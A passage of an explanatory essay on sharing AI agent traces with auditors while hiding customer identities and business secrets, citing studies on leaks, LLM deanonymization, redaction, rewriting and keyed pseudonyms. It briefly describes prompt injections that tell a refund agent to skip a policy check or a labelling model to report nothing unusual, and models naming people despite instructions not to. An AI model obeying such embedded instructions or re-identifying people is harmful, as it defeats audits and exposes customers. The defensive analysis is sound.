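| user request | the late pallets, the shop opening and the city |
| retrieved documents | the refund policy, with its 5,000-euro threshold |
| tool arguments | "shelving, 3 pallets, 9 days late" |
| tool outputs | the order record, with the customer's name and delivery address |
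| messages between agents | a summary of the claim for the payment agent |
| memory | a note that this customer is opening a shop and may order again |
| reasoning | notes on whether the delay justifies a full refund |

Some of this text is sensitive even though it doesn't identify anyone, because it can contain what *RedAct* (2026) calls procedural skills, such as formulas and thresholds. Recorded sessions of coding agents can also contain private code and credentials (*SWE-WhatIf*, 2026).

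Deleting the customer's message would leave the same details in the tool arguments, the summary and the model's notes. The recording format can also make it harder to separate the message from the other text. OpenTelemetry's *gen ai* page describes a field that holds the chat history given to a model. In its example, the field contains a user's question about the weather in Paris, the arguments of the resulting tool call and the tool's answer. An exporter would have to parse the field to keep the arguments and drop the user's words.

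An agent's memory can introduce details about people unrelated to the case. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, data that an agent stores in one interaction can appear in another, including other users' records. The trace of case 9 might therefore mention a different customer whose pallets were also late.

### How much unnecessary data agents pass on

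In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how often agents write down private data that their task doesn't require. They designed 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, such as scheduling a patient's appointment. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 private fields, but the task needed only three. They counted any other field that appeared in the agents' text as a leak.

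The scenarios were run on five models (Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. This produced 4,979 usable traces.

| Where a leak appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| messages between agents | none exist | 68.8% |
| shared memory | none exists | 46.7% |
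| any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the traces, the two agents' final output contained no sensitive information but their internal text did. A retailer that read only the agent's replies to customers would therefore underestimate how sensitive its traces are.

The comparison between 43.2% and 68.9% is less informative than it looks because the main test examined only a single agent's final output, not the arguments it sent to tools or the reasoning it wrote out. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded private data to tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and the data appeared in their reasoning logs even more often.

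A "leak" here means that an agent shared more than the task required, even if no outsider saw it. Half of the scenarios included an attack, but this seems to have made little difference, since messages between agents contained leaks in 69.3% of the traces without one. In a separate test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, the rate was only 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks in the main test, but the 69.3% figure contradicts this. The rates probably depend a lot on how a test is set up, so they don't predict what a particular company would find in its traces.

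The five models are also old. *AgentSCOPE* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and again found that checking only final outputs underestimates the problem. *AgentCIScope* (2026) ran 936 tasks with agents based on newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. These agents leaked relatively little, but the rate depended on the software around the model. Repeating a task also exposed leaks that the first run had not, so a retailer can't assume from one clean run that the next will be clean.

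### Identifying people from released text

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI at work, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned a publication. Language models with web search linked six of these 24 to specific works, taking about four minutes and costing less than 50 cents per interview. The descriptions of research projects were distinctive enough to act as identifiers. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

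In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the scientists. They judged nine matches correct and two wrong, and had to do this by hand because nobody outside Anthropic knows who the participants were. For a test with known answers, they took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the direct identifiers. The model named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. People who link to their own profiles aren't trying to hide, so the success rate is probably higher than it would be for typical anonymous accounts.

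In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) created interviews whose subjects are known. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work, then had a language model use these public facts to write a fictional interview with each person. The interviews hinted at direct identifiers instead of stating them, and reviewers removed any that were still stated. Human judges could not tell the fictional interviews from real ones.

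The five best of 15 model configurations named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the subjects. Blocking web search would not have removed the risk, since three models named 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. For six configurations, the answers that the model marked as highly confident were correct 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could rely on those and discard the rest.

### From interviews to agent traces

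People with a public presence who talk at length about their work are unusually easy to identify. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That result isn't directly comparable with the 47%, because they used a smaller model and some correct matches may have been impossible to verify. But the 47% is not an estimate for the general population, as Wen and Li warn.

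A refund request is also shorter than an interview, and most purchases are not mentioned anywhere on the web. The damaged sofa in case 7 is unlikely to help a stranger identify the customer. Case 9 is riskier because shops advertise their openings.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested text closer to an agent's ordinary work. From 1,916 ChatGPT sessions they selected 30 that touched on private matters, and masked names, email addresses and file paths. A model with web search identified one person, a member of the researchers' own group. Location, role, research topic and the timing of events narrowed the search over several messages, though none was enough alone. In most of the other conversations, the model could narrow the search only to a broad group. Ko and colleagues say that such case studies can't establish how often identification succeeds.

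They also tested old search logs, which resemble the queries an agent sends to a search tool. They chose 40 histories with repeated mentions of places, jobs or unusual interests, and from these the model produced ten identities that they could confirm.

The closest evidence on agent traces comes from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real sessions with coding agents. Its publishers removed names, contact details and credentials from the prompts and answers. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) also removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names. They then tried to match the newest quarter of the sessions to earlier sessions by known users. At a setting that wrongly accepted 10% of unknown users, they correctly linked at least one session for 50% to 75% of about 30 known users. In a much larger collection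 of ordinary chats, the share of known users they linked was about 10%.

A user counted as identified if at least one session was matched to them. This makes success more likely for the coding users, who averaged 27 sessions each, than for the chat users, who averaged seven. The attacker also needs earlier sessions with names attached, which a model provider may have but an outside auditor normally doesn't.

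An auditor could still use the text to link sessions from the same person. Pham and colleagues grouped anonymous coding sessions by author and scored about 0.45 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect and simple baselines scored 0.1 to 0.3. Exporting the text would therefore partly undo the benefit of giving every refund request a new pseudonym.

Auditors who use AI to read the logs might also identify customers by accident. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables that had one person in common and asked for an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 linked the two records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in at most 25%. An instruction to protect privacy cut both rates to 7% or less. But when Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already found it. The name would then be in the trace of the auditor's own AI tool.

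### Pattern matching and entity recognition

The simplest defence searches for text with a known format, such as an email address or a card number. The customer's message in case 9 contains no such text. Entity recognition uses a trained model to find names, places, organisations and dates. It would replace "Trieste" and "Saturday", but leave the mentions of the shop opening and the three late pallets of shelving.

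Both methods miss private facts stated in ordinary words. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared ways of detecting leaks in 1,000 trace segments. Searching for markers they had planted in the data found 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns and entity recognition raised this to 18%, while a language model found 93%. Agents often paraphrase, for instance writing that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnostic code.

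Wen and Li tested entity masking on a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. The masking changed 0.42% of the characters and lowered the models' average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%. At least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews.

*Redakto* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Legal and medical texts remained about as useful after redaction as before, for the tasks tested. This is compatible with the findings on identification, because a method that changes so little of a text will usually preserve both its usefulness and its clues to identity.

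The audit loses little if the exporter replaces each identifier with a consistent token. If the exporter deletes order numbers instead, the auditor can't tell whether the agent looked up the order that the customer asked about. Similarly, if the retailer had sent the pallets to Trento by mistake, using one placeholder for every city would make the request and the delivery record appear to agree, whereas "city 1" and "city 2" would show the mismatch. Patterns can also match the wrong text, such as a ticket number that looks like a US social security number.

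Masking can also happen while the agents are working. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that removed unneeded fields from agents' memory and the messages between them. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Masking at export doesn't affect the agents' work, but it makes the auditor's work harder. Filtering during the run helps an audit because the auditor sees the same messages that the agents received.

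### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can remove clues that have no fixed form, for example by changing "three pallets of shelving" to "a delivery". *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews. An earlier attack had linked each interview to one person or a small group. Three models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees from the anonymised versions.

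To measure how much content was kept, the researchers paired facts about each person's background with facts about what the person said. They then counted how many of the 4,758 pairs a judging model could still recover.

| Method | Still identified, of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| entity masking | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| one rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| one rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
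| repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
| differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The detailed instruction listed what to preserve as well as what to change, and roughly twice as many people remained identifiable with it as with the short one. A company that asks a chatbot to "anonymise this but keep everything important" may get a similar result.

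AURA separates the choice of what to hide from the choice of what to write in its place:

1. A model with web search looks for details that could identify this particular person, beyond a standard list of eight attributes such as age, location and occupation.
2. Another model repeatedly guesses these attributes from the text and rewrites the passages that gave them away. A comparison with the original then shows which passages need masking.
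3. The program generates several replacements for those passages only. It rejects versions that are too specific if it can, picks the one that reveals least, and uses the amount of content lost to break ties.

The search in step 1 seems to matter most for privacy. With only the eight standard attributes, 3 to 14 people remained identifiable. Li and colleagues stress that AURA gives no formal guarantee, and a stronger model could find clues that these three missed.

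Differentially private rewriting has a guarantee, but in this test it applied to each word or word fragment separately. At ε = 10, a 17-word message has a total ε of at least 170, yet none of the measured content survived. At ε = 140, the guarantee allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 10⁶⁰ for a single word, which in practice is no protection. Any remaining protection must have come from the damage to the text.

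Rewriting text may not stop a reader from linking sessions by the same author. Pham and colleagues tried one tool that changes writing style and another that replaces identifiers and removes habits such as unusual capitalisation. Neither reduced the share of re-identified users much, because matching any one of a user's sessions is enough to re-identify them.

The main drawback of rewriting for an audit is that the auditor no longer sees what the agent read or wrote. If a customer's message contained a hidden instruction to skip the policy check, the rewriting model might remove it, and the auditor would see an unexplained violation. The auditor also couldn't judge whether the agent promised something against policy in its closing message.

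AURA might turn the message in case 9 into "a delivery is late and we have a business event soon". The auditor could then see why the customer complained, but not whether the agent gave the policy tool the right number of days. The scores for content kept are a poor measure of this kind of loss, since Li and colleagues designed them for researchers who study people's experiences and opinions. An audit of refunds depends on exact numbers and dates, and a method that penalises specific details is likely to blur them.

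Replacing true details with plausible false ones would be worse. Wen and Li found that this lowered the attacking models' average success to 34.2%, about the same as removing the riskiest passages. But if "nine days late" became "two days late", a correct refund could look like a violation, and the auditor would have no way of knowing that the detail was false. Some of the models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

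### Replacing text with fixed categories

The exporter can also drop the text and record a few facts about it, chosen from a fixed list. For case 9, these might be "reason: late delivery", "customer: business" and "message contains instructions to the agent: no". Such values recur, so grouping and noise work on them again. In tests of tool calls by Duan and colleagues, the names and order of the calls alone revealed almost nothing about the user, which suggests that this is much safer than exporting text.

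Each new category makes the groups smaller, though. Six reasons, two types of customer and a yes-or-no flag give 24 combinations, and five variants raise that to 120. A log of 1,000 refunds would average about eight cases per combination, and many combinations would have fewer. The exporter should therefore include only the categories that the auditor's rules require.

Fixed categories lose more evidence than any other method except the strictest differentially private rewriting. The category "late delivery" omits how late the delivery was, so the auditor would miss a misread delivery date. Unanticipated kinds of misconduct end up under "other". A sudden rise in that category could be a warning, but the auditor would have to ask for the original texts to find out what had happened.

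The labels may also be wrong. If a language model assigns them, a message that tells the refund agent to skip a check could also tell the labelling model to report nothing unusual. An auditor who has only the labels can't detect this. As a precaution, someone with access to the text can label a random sample by hand and report how often these labels match the original ones.

It may also help to log a hash of each text, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is altered even slightly. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in systems of several agents, suggests replacing sensitive inputs and outputs with redacted or hashed versions. If the retailer later shows the auditor the message from case 9, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the log to confirm that the retailer hasn't altered the message since the export. Until then,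 the hash reveals almost nothing about a long message. Hashing protects short values less well, because anyone can hash a list of port cities and look for a match.

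## Business secrets that remain after names are removed

Many business secrets are facts about a process as a whole, and these can remain in a log after names are removed. For example, even if the exporter deletes every name and all free text from the refund log, and nobody can link a case to a customer, a reader can still see that the agent sends refunds above about 5,000 euros to a human.

| Secret | Where it appears in a log without names |
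|---|---|
| approval limit | the amounts that go to a human |
| price rule | refunds that are always the same share of the order price |
| supplier | the name of a tool, such as one delivery firm's tracking service |
| volume | the number of cases per day |
| workflow | the usual order of steps |

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, give the example of a cloud provider that shares performance records of its computers but may want to hide the proportion of each type of server it uses. No single record contains this secret, so deleting individual records would not protect it. Cloud companies faced this problem well before AI agents. Reiss and Hellerstein (2012), in *Obfuscatory obscanturism*, describe a way to release such records, which they call "systematic obfuscation".

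### Inferring the approval limit

In the refund log, the agent paid 300, 1,200, 2,000, 2,900 and 4,800 euros without asking a human. It asked before paying 5,200, 6,100, 7,500 and 9,000 euros. The limit for refunds without human approval must therefore lie between 4,800 and 5,200 euros, and most readers would guess 5,000.

Software can do the same for more complicated rules. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (2023) describes decision mining, which discovers decision rules from event logs and can detect when they change. Elkoumy and colleagues list decision mining among the ordinary tasks of process mining, so an auditor's standard software may well include it.

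A larger log usually makes individual customers safer, because more of them share a sequence of events, but it also makes it easier to infer the limit above which payments need approval. With 1,000 payments spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 euros, the largest payment without approval and the smallest with approval would be about 20 euros apart on average.

The exporter could replace the amounts with bands of 4,000 euros:

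| Amount band (euros) | Paid without approval | Paid after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4,000 | 4 | 0 |
| 4,000–8,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 8,000–12,000 | 0 | 1 |

Only the middle band contains payments both with and without approval, so an attacker can now tell only that the limit is between 4,000 and 8,000 euros, a range of 4,000 euros instead of 400. But one in four payments in that band went through without approval, so if the amounts are spread evenly, the limit should be a quarter of the way up the band, at 5,000 euros. Four payments are too few to make this estimate reliable, but with thousands, an attacker who knew roughly how refund amounts are distributed could estimate the limit quite well.

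The bands also hide information the auditor needs. Case 4, for 4,800 euros, had no approval and didn't need any, but in the banded log even an auditor who knows the limit can't tell whether it complied. Bands of 5,000 euros would avoid this, but they would put the limit on the edge between two bands. In a large log, readers could then infer the limit from the point where cases switch from never having approval to always having it.

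Deleting the approval step (A) instead of the amounts may not work either. In case 7, the payment came 29 minutes after the policy check, while in case 8 it came five seconds after the look-up. If other approvals also take minutes, a reader could use the delays to tell which refunds went to a human. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) explains that, in general, removing a sensitive column is not enough because other columns are often correlated with it.

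### Why protection for individuals leaves the limit visible

Grouping preserves patterns that many cases share, including the approval rule, which applies to every large refund. If the retailer had thousands of refunds and exported amount bands with the grouped sequences, the rule would still be visible even if each group contained hundreds of customers.

Differential privacy is also designed to preserve such common facts. Suppose a log has 10,000 payments spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 euros, and the retailer releases the number of human approvals in each 100-euro band, which contains about 100 payments. The true count of approvals is 0 in bands below the 5,000-euro limit and about 100 in bands above it. At ε = 1, the noise added to each count is within ±3 95% of the time, so the jump at the limit is obvious. At ε = 0.1, the noise is within ±30 95% of the time, and the jump is still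 easy to see.

Lin and colleagues use an average to explain the same weakness. The usual noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so it doesn't shift the average of the data, and an attacker can still estimate that average from the release. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings note that differential privacy gives some protection to groups of records, but only if the group is small compared with the dataset. That doesn't protect a rule that governs every refund, because the rule involves all the records.

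### Hiding a chosen fact

Some researchers have designed guarantees for facts about a whole dataset. *Attribute Privacy* uses a framework called Pufferfish, in which the data owner names pairs of possible facts that the reader must not be able to tell apart. For the refund log, the pair could be a limit of 5,000 euros and a limit of 6,000. A method M that processes the log X then has to satisfy, for every set S of possible results,

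Pr[M(X) ∈ S | limit is 5,000] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) ∈ S | limit is 6,000] + δ

and the same with the two limits exchanged. The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, but it compares two versions of the rule instead of two logs that differ by one case.

Such a method must hide whether refunds between 5,000 and 6,000 euros go to a human, which an auditor needs to know to test the approval rule. An auditor who only wants to know whether a policy check came before each payment may lose much less information, because the method doesn't need to hide the policy checks unless they are correlated with the approval limit.

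Lin and colleagues measure privacy more directly, as the chance that the best attacker guesses the secret to within a chosen margin. Their method divides the possible values of the secret into bins and releases data that reveal only the bin. They also prove that each level of privacy requires a minimum distortion of the data, and that their method comes close to this minimum in several cases. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen, 2022) tests related methods against an actual attack on dataset-wide facts. These methods made the attack less effective and kept the data much more useful than a crude extension of differential privacy to large groups did.

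These methods need more development before they can protect an event log. Lin and colleagues protect secrets such as an average or a percentile in numbers drawn from a known type of distribution. An approval limit, by contrast, connects an amount to a step in a sequence. To blur the limit in a released log, the exporter would have to add or remove approvals for refunds near it, which would hide or invent violations of the approval rule.

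### What process mining offers for confidentiality

In their 2021 review, Elkoumy and colleagues found no method that dealt with threats to both privacy and confidentiality, though their own table has two partial exceptions. Both let several organisations analyse their combined logs under encryption, and one also adds noise to the resulting directly-follows graph. The confidentiality methods they reviewed mostly rely on encryption, which keeps unauthorised people from reading a log. An auditor is authorised and would see the approval limit once the log was decrypted.

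*Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) describes a method that lets organisations check a process they share without revealing their internal activities. They exchange only the activities that send messages to another organisation or receive messages from one. If the retailer used this method with its payment provider, the provider would see the payment order but not the policy check. This suits business partners, but an auditor of the refund agent mainly wants to see the policy check.

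*Privacy and Confidentiality Requirements Engineering for Process Data* (Haertel, Mangler and colleagues, 2025) presents a seven-phase method for an earlier step, finding out what a company considers secret. Process analysts and managers first go through the process and ask, for example, whether the name of a step reveals a proprietary service, or whether a web address reveals the company's network. The analysts then rate each data element from 1 to 5 on six questions. Three concern risk: how sensitive the element is, how likely someone is to infer a secret from it, and how much harm that would do. The other three concern the element's role in the process. The final decisions are made in a workshop with managers and the legal team.

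Haertel and colleagues tried this at two manufacturing companies. The interviews and preparation took about five hours for each.

- At the first company, only some of the activity names were confidential. The workshop decided to generalise all of them anyway, because outsiders might misinterpret them. The data elements that the company considered safe to publish contributed little to understanding the process.
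- At the second, a public version would have lost most of the data. Only the duration of cases and the frequency of certain repeated steps would have remained.

The first company also worried more about publishing many cases than one, because a single case describes the manufacture of one product, while many together reveal production volumes, slow periods and quality problems. Some secrets appeared only when two columns, such as times and product numbers, were combined. The method therefore treats elements that depend on each other as a cluster and protects the whole cluster as strictly as its most sensitive element requires.

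Haertel and colleagues average all six ratings into one confidentiality score in their worked example, so an element scores higher if the process depends on it. If the retailer gave its approval limit a 4 on each question about risk and a 5 on each question about its role, the limit would score 4.5. An equally risky element that the agent never used would score 2.5. The method allows other weights, but with a simple average the retailer would be most inclined to withhold the facts that determine the agent's decisions, which are the facts an auditor needs most.

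### Copying a private skill from agent traces

Agent traces can also expose know-how, which developers often package as a skill, a set of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. A refund skill might contain the approval limit, a formula for partial refunds and the order of the checks. Even if the retailer keeps the skill private, a reader may be able to reconstruct it from the agent's recorded actions.

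*RedAct* measures this with 75 long tasks and 154 skills from seven fields, including finance and chemistry. The researchers had agents solve the tasks with the skills, gave the traces to three methods for copying know-how, and tested whether the copies helped other agents with the same tasks. They then repeated the test with traces rewritten to protect the skills. These are averages over six models:

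| What the second agent had | Steps completed correctly |
|---|---|
| no skill | 68.0% |
| the original skill | 76.5% |
| know-how copied from raw traces | 71.8–73.7% |
| know-how copied from rewritten traces | 65.5–67.5% |

The original skill improved agents' performance by 8.5 percentage points, and the raw traces preserved 3.8 to 5.7 points of that gain (44.7% to 67.1%). With the rewritten traces, agents performed slightly worse than with no skill.

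The rewriting has two stages. First, a language model reads the private skill and lists the formulas, thresholds, tool choices and checks that need protection, and a person removes duplicates. Another model then replaces these details in the agent's messages and tool calls with general descriptions. The list is important because rewriting without it still passed on 51.6% of the skill's benefit in a test with one model and one copying method.

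Even with the list, 29.4% of the protected items remained in the traces. One published example is about the causes of warming in a lake. The rewritten messages no longer name the statistical method, factor analysis, but the agent's script output still contains a table of factor loadings, from which a statistician would recognise the method at once.

Geng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Matter*, studied an attacker who can use the agent but sees neither the skill nor any correct answers. Their method, SigLeak, makes up ordinary tasks and has the agent do each one twice, once as usual and once with instructions to use no skills. A language model compares the two runs, attributes the differences to the hidden skill and writes a copy of it. They tested the method on five kinds of task.

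| What the copier had | Average gain in success rate |
|---|---|
| a description of the task only | 3.25 points |
| six runs with the skill | 3.74 points |
| 12 pairs of runs, with and without the skill (SigLeak) | 6.88 points |
| the original skill | about 9.0 points |

SigLeak's copies matched only about a fifth of the original rules but recovered about three quarters of the benefit, which suggests that someone can benefit from a skill without copying most of it.

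An auditor with a fixed set of traces can't rerun the agent without its skill, so the six ordinary runs are the closest comparison to an audit. They added only half a point to what a model could write from the task description alone. This casts some doubt on the higher figures in *RedAct*, which has no comparison with a skill written from the description alone or with traces from agents that never had the skill. Part of the 44.7% to 67.1% may have come from general knowledge or from seeing worked examples. But the copying methods in *RedAct* had more traces to use, about 50 successful ones per task, and a real audit might involve thousands.

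### What changes when the reader is an auditor

Both studies assume that whoever reads the traces wants to copy the procedure. An auditor normally has no use for a refund skill, and a contract can forbid copying it. The greater danger is that the traces reach others, for example if the audit firm also works for a competitor or someone steals its files.

How much a thief would gain depends on what the agent does. In *RedAct*, know-how copied from raw traces added 2.1 to 2.7 points on easy tasks and 6.5 to 10.5 on hard ones. A refund agent's routine is probably not worth much to other retailers, though dishonest customers could exploit its refund limit. The routine of an agent that screens drugs or values companies is worth more to competitors.

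An event log without text would omit the formulas and most thresholds but keep the tool names and the order of steps, which can be part of the secret. Neither study tested how much of a skill someone could copy from the tool names and the order of steps alone.

The rewritten traces kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the audit fields, which are the final answers, tool names, file paths and column names that the benchmark's automatic checks use. These fields show whether the agent finished its task, but reveal much less about whether it followed a policy on the way. Two people also rated 50 rewritten traces for their usefulness in an audit and gave them an average of 6.48 out of 10. On that scale, 5 to 6 means a reader can roughly tell what the agent did but can't locate specific errors, and 7 to 8 means the main workflow is clear but some details are missing.

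A bigger problem is that the rewriting model is told not to mark what it removes and to replace specialised checks with phrases such as "validated output structure". Suppose the refund agent had compared a claim for 7,500 euros with an outdated limit of 8,000 and paid it without approval. The rewritten trace might record only that the agent validated the request, so the auditor would see neither the error nor any sign that something was missing.

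The method can also add steps that never happened, as watermarks. If someone trains a model on the traces, the model may learn to add similar steps, and the owner can later test for this. One type of watermark inserts a statement beginning "I verified that" after a tool result. In an audit of whether an agent made its checks, that statement would be invented evidence. An auditor should insist on traces without watermarks of this kind.

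The owner could instead give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked one can be traced to whoever received it. *SkillCODER* (2026) calls this an established technique for software, but notes that skills are harder to trace because a thief can hide a stolen one behind an agent that paraphrases its output. For an audit, the copies would have to differ only in ways that don't affect the evidence, such as layout.

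### Who decides what is secret

An outsider can't easily recognise a business secret. A card number is recognisable by its format, but 5,000 euros could be a confidential limit or a price from the public catalogue. *RedAct* therefore leaves the labelling to the owner of the skill, and Haertel and colleagues leave it to the company's analysts, managers and lawyers. For the refund agent, the retailer would label its own rules, and the software vendor would have to label its prompts and tool designs.

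The deployer then decides which parts of its own conduct the auditor may see. It could label the policy check secret, and then the auditor couldn't test any payment. It could also withhold case 8 on the grounds that the case followed a confidential procedure for exceptions. The remaining log would have nine cases and eight payments, with a policy check before every payment.

Companies can remove evidence from a log without acting in bad faith, because they have ordinary commercial reasons to hide their failures. The manufacturer in the study by Haertel and colleagues was concerned that its log would reveal quality problems and show whether it complied with legal requirements, both of which an auditor would look for. The labelling instructions in *RedAct* also count "explicit prohibitions or mandates" as information to protect. A rule that the agent must never pay without a policy check would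 fit that description, so the tool might remove the rule that the auditor came to test.

The EU Data Act's rules on data from connected products, such as cars and machines, offer a possible model. Alston & Bird (2025) explain that the Act has no general exemption for trade secrets. The data holder must identify the secret data and try to agree on safeguards with the recipient. According to the text of the Act published by Hannes Snellman, the holder must also identify trade secrets in the accompanying metadata. An audit agreement could similarly require extra protection for evidence labelled secret instead of automatically excluding it.

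Several precautions would make false labels harder to use or easier to detect:

- The retailer and the auditor agree on the secret columns before the audit period begins. The retailer then can't declare something secret because of what a particular case shows.
- The exporter leaves a visible marker wherever it withholds a value. The auditor can then report that a rule was impossible to check, and doesn't mistake a withheld policy check for a missing one.
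- The auditor compares the log with an independent total. The retailer's bank statement shows refunds of 39,000 euros for that morning, but without case 8 the log adds up to 37,000.
- Someone whom both sides trust inspects a random sample of the withheld values. If a tenth of the labels were unjustified, a sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time.

The last of these is unlikely to catch a single false label. If the retailer had withheld 1,000 values and only the one from case 8 was unjustified, a sample of 30 would miss it 97% of the time. The sample should therefore include every withheld value from cases that led to a complaint or that don't match the bank statement.

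## Exports that keep the evidence and withhold the identities

Grouping, noise and rewriting all start with the complete log and alter it until it seems safe to share. An exporter can instead start with an empty table and add only what the auditor needs to answer an agreed question. For example, the auditor of the refund agent can find out whether a policy check came before each payment without seeing the customers' names or the amounts.

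### Agreeing on the question first

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a practice from professional auditing, where the parties settle the criteria before anyone examines the evidence. A claim about an agent is auditable if it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each of them
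- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent follows the refund policy" fails this test, but "Every refund the agent paid in March met version 3 of the policy" could pass if the retailer also names the records, such as the agent's log, the approval system's log and the bank's list of payments.

The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. One proven violation contradicts the claim, so case 8 would be enough. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every payment and that each payment complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor reports which record was missing.

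Zhao also recommends that a system outside the agent's control write a second record of important actions, containing only the fields that the decision rule needs. An exporter can apply the same limit to what it releases.

### Comparison facts

A comparison fact is a statement that the exporter computes from the raw record and releases in place of the values it compared. For case 8, the export would contain "check before payment: no; amount above approval limit: no; approval present: no". It would not contain the amount, the customer or the limit. The ten refund cases would look like this:

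| Cases | Check before payment | Amount above approval limit | Approval present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | no | no |
| 5–7 and 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no |
| 10 | no payment | no payment | no payment |

The auditor can see the violation in case 8, which k-anonymity with groups of three had hidden. Case 9 no longer stands out, because the export omits its repeated look-ups. Cases 8 and 10 are still unique, but a reader who recognises them learns much less. For example, a colleague who knows about the refusal in case 10 could previously see that the amount was 700 euros, but now learns nothing new.

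Someone who knows the refund amounts could use the export to estimate the approval limit. The bank knows all nine amounts. If it also learned from the export that four were above the limit, it could sort the amounts and narrow the limit to the same 400-euro range that the original log reveals. An auditor who checks the export against an itemised bank statement could do the same. The exporter can prevent this by merging the last two columns into one, "approval rule met", which is "yes" for all nine payments. But the auditor then has to trust the exporter's interpretation of the rule as well as its arithmetic.

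Each fact also needs precise wording. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, an agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email, but the system that issues permissions has no approval for it. A fact based on the agent's own log would still read "approval present: yes". For refunds, that entry should mean that the approval system recorded an approval for this amount and recipient before the payment.

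The exporter also has to make each comparison itself instead of copying the agent's conclusion. If the agent used an outdated limit, for example, copying its note that the amount was within the limit would hide the mistake. Besides true and false, facts need a third value, "unknown", for when a record is missing, so that the auditor doesn't mistake a lost log for a skipped check.

### Pseudonyms that last for one run

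Sometimes the auditor needs to make comparisons that nobody listed in advance. The export can allow this by replacing each identifier with a pseudonym that stays the same within one run and changes in the next. If the agent looks up the wrong person's order, the export might show a request from customer 7f3a and an order belonging to customer c119. The auditor can see the mismatch without knowing who either customer is. If customer 7f3a makes another request in a new run a week later, the export uses a different pseudonym.

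Plain hashes of email addresses would be open to the same guessing attack as hashes of other short values. Zimmer, Petersen and colleagues (2019), in *PEEPLL*, use a keyed hash, which combines the identifier with a secret key. The usual kind is called an HMAC. Their system derives a new key from a master secret for each period, so that nobody can link a person's records across periods without the secret. The same method works with runs instead of periods:

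run key = HMAC(master key, run identifier)

pseudonym = HMAC(run key, customer identifier)

Within a run, a customer always gets the same pseudonym because the key and the identifier do not change. Each new run uses a new key, so it produces new pseudonyms.

*Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018) points out that anyone who obtains the key can reverse the pseudonyms as easily as plain hashes, by trying every likely name. According to *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017), a predictable key protects no better than an ordinary hash. The retailer should therefore generate the master key at random and never give it to the auditor. It can keep the key to trace a pseudonym back to a customer if an investigation requires it, or delete the key after the audit.

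An exporter must also match different identifiers for the same customer. "Anna@example.com" and "anna@example.com" have unrelated hashes, so the auditor would see two customers where there is one. If the request contains an email address but the order record contains an account number, the exporter has to look up the account for that address before it computes the pseudonym.

Pseudonyms only show whether two values are equal. They can't show whether 7,500 is more than 5,000, so rules about amounts still need comparison facts. Pseudonyms also change between runs, so if a customer split a 6,000-euro claim into two requests handled in separate runs, the auditor would miss the split. The exporter could reveal it by adding a fact such as "total refunds for this order exceed the approval limit: yes".

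### A test of 15 ways to export a trace

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested how much different exports reveal and whether they still contain enough evidence to repair a fault. They built three synthetic workflows with invented customers. One selects a customer's records from a file, another reconciles customers' totals in a database, and the third adds up transactions for a report. They introduced seven types of fault:

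- wrong settings for reading data
- outdated references
- incomplete scans of the data
- writing the output in the wrong mode
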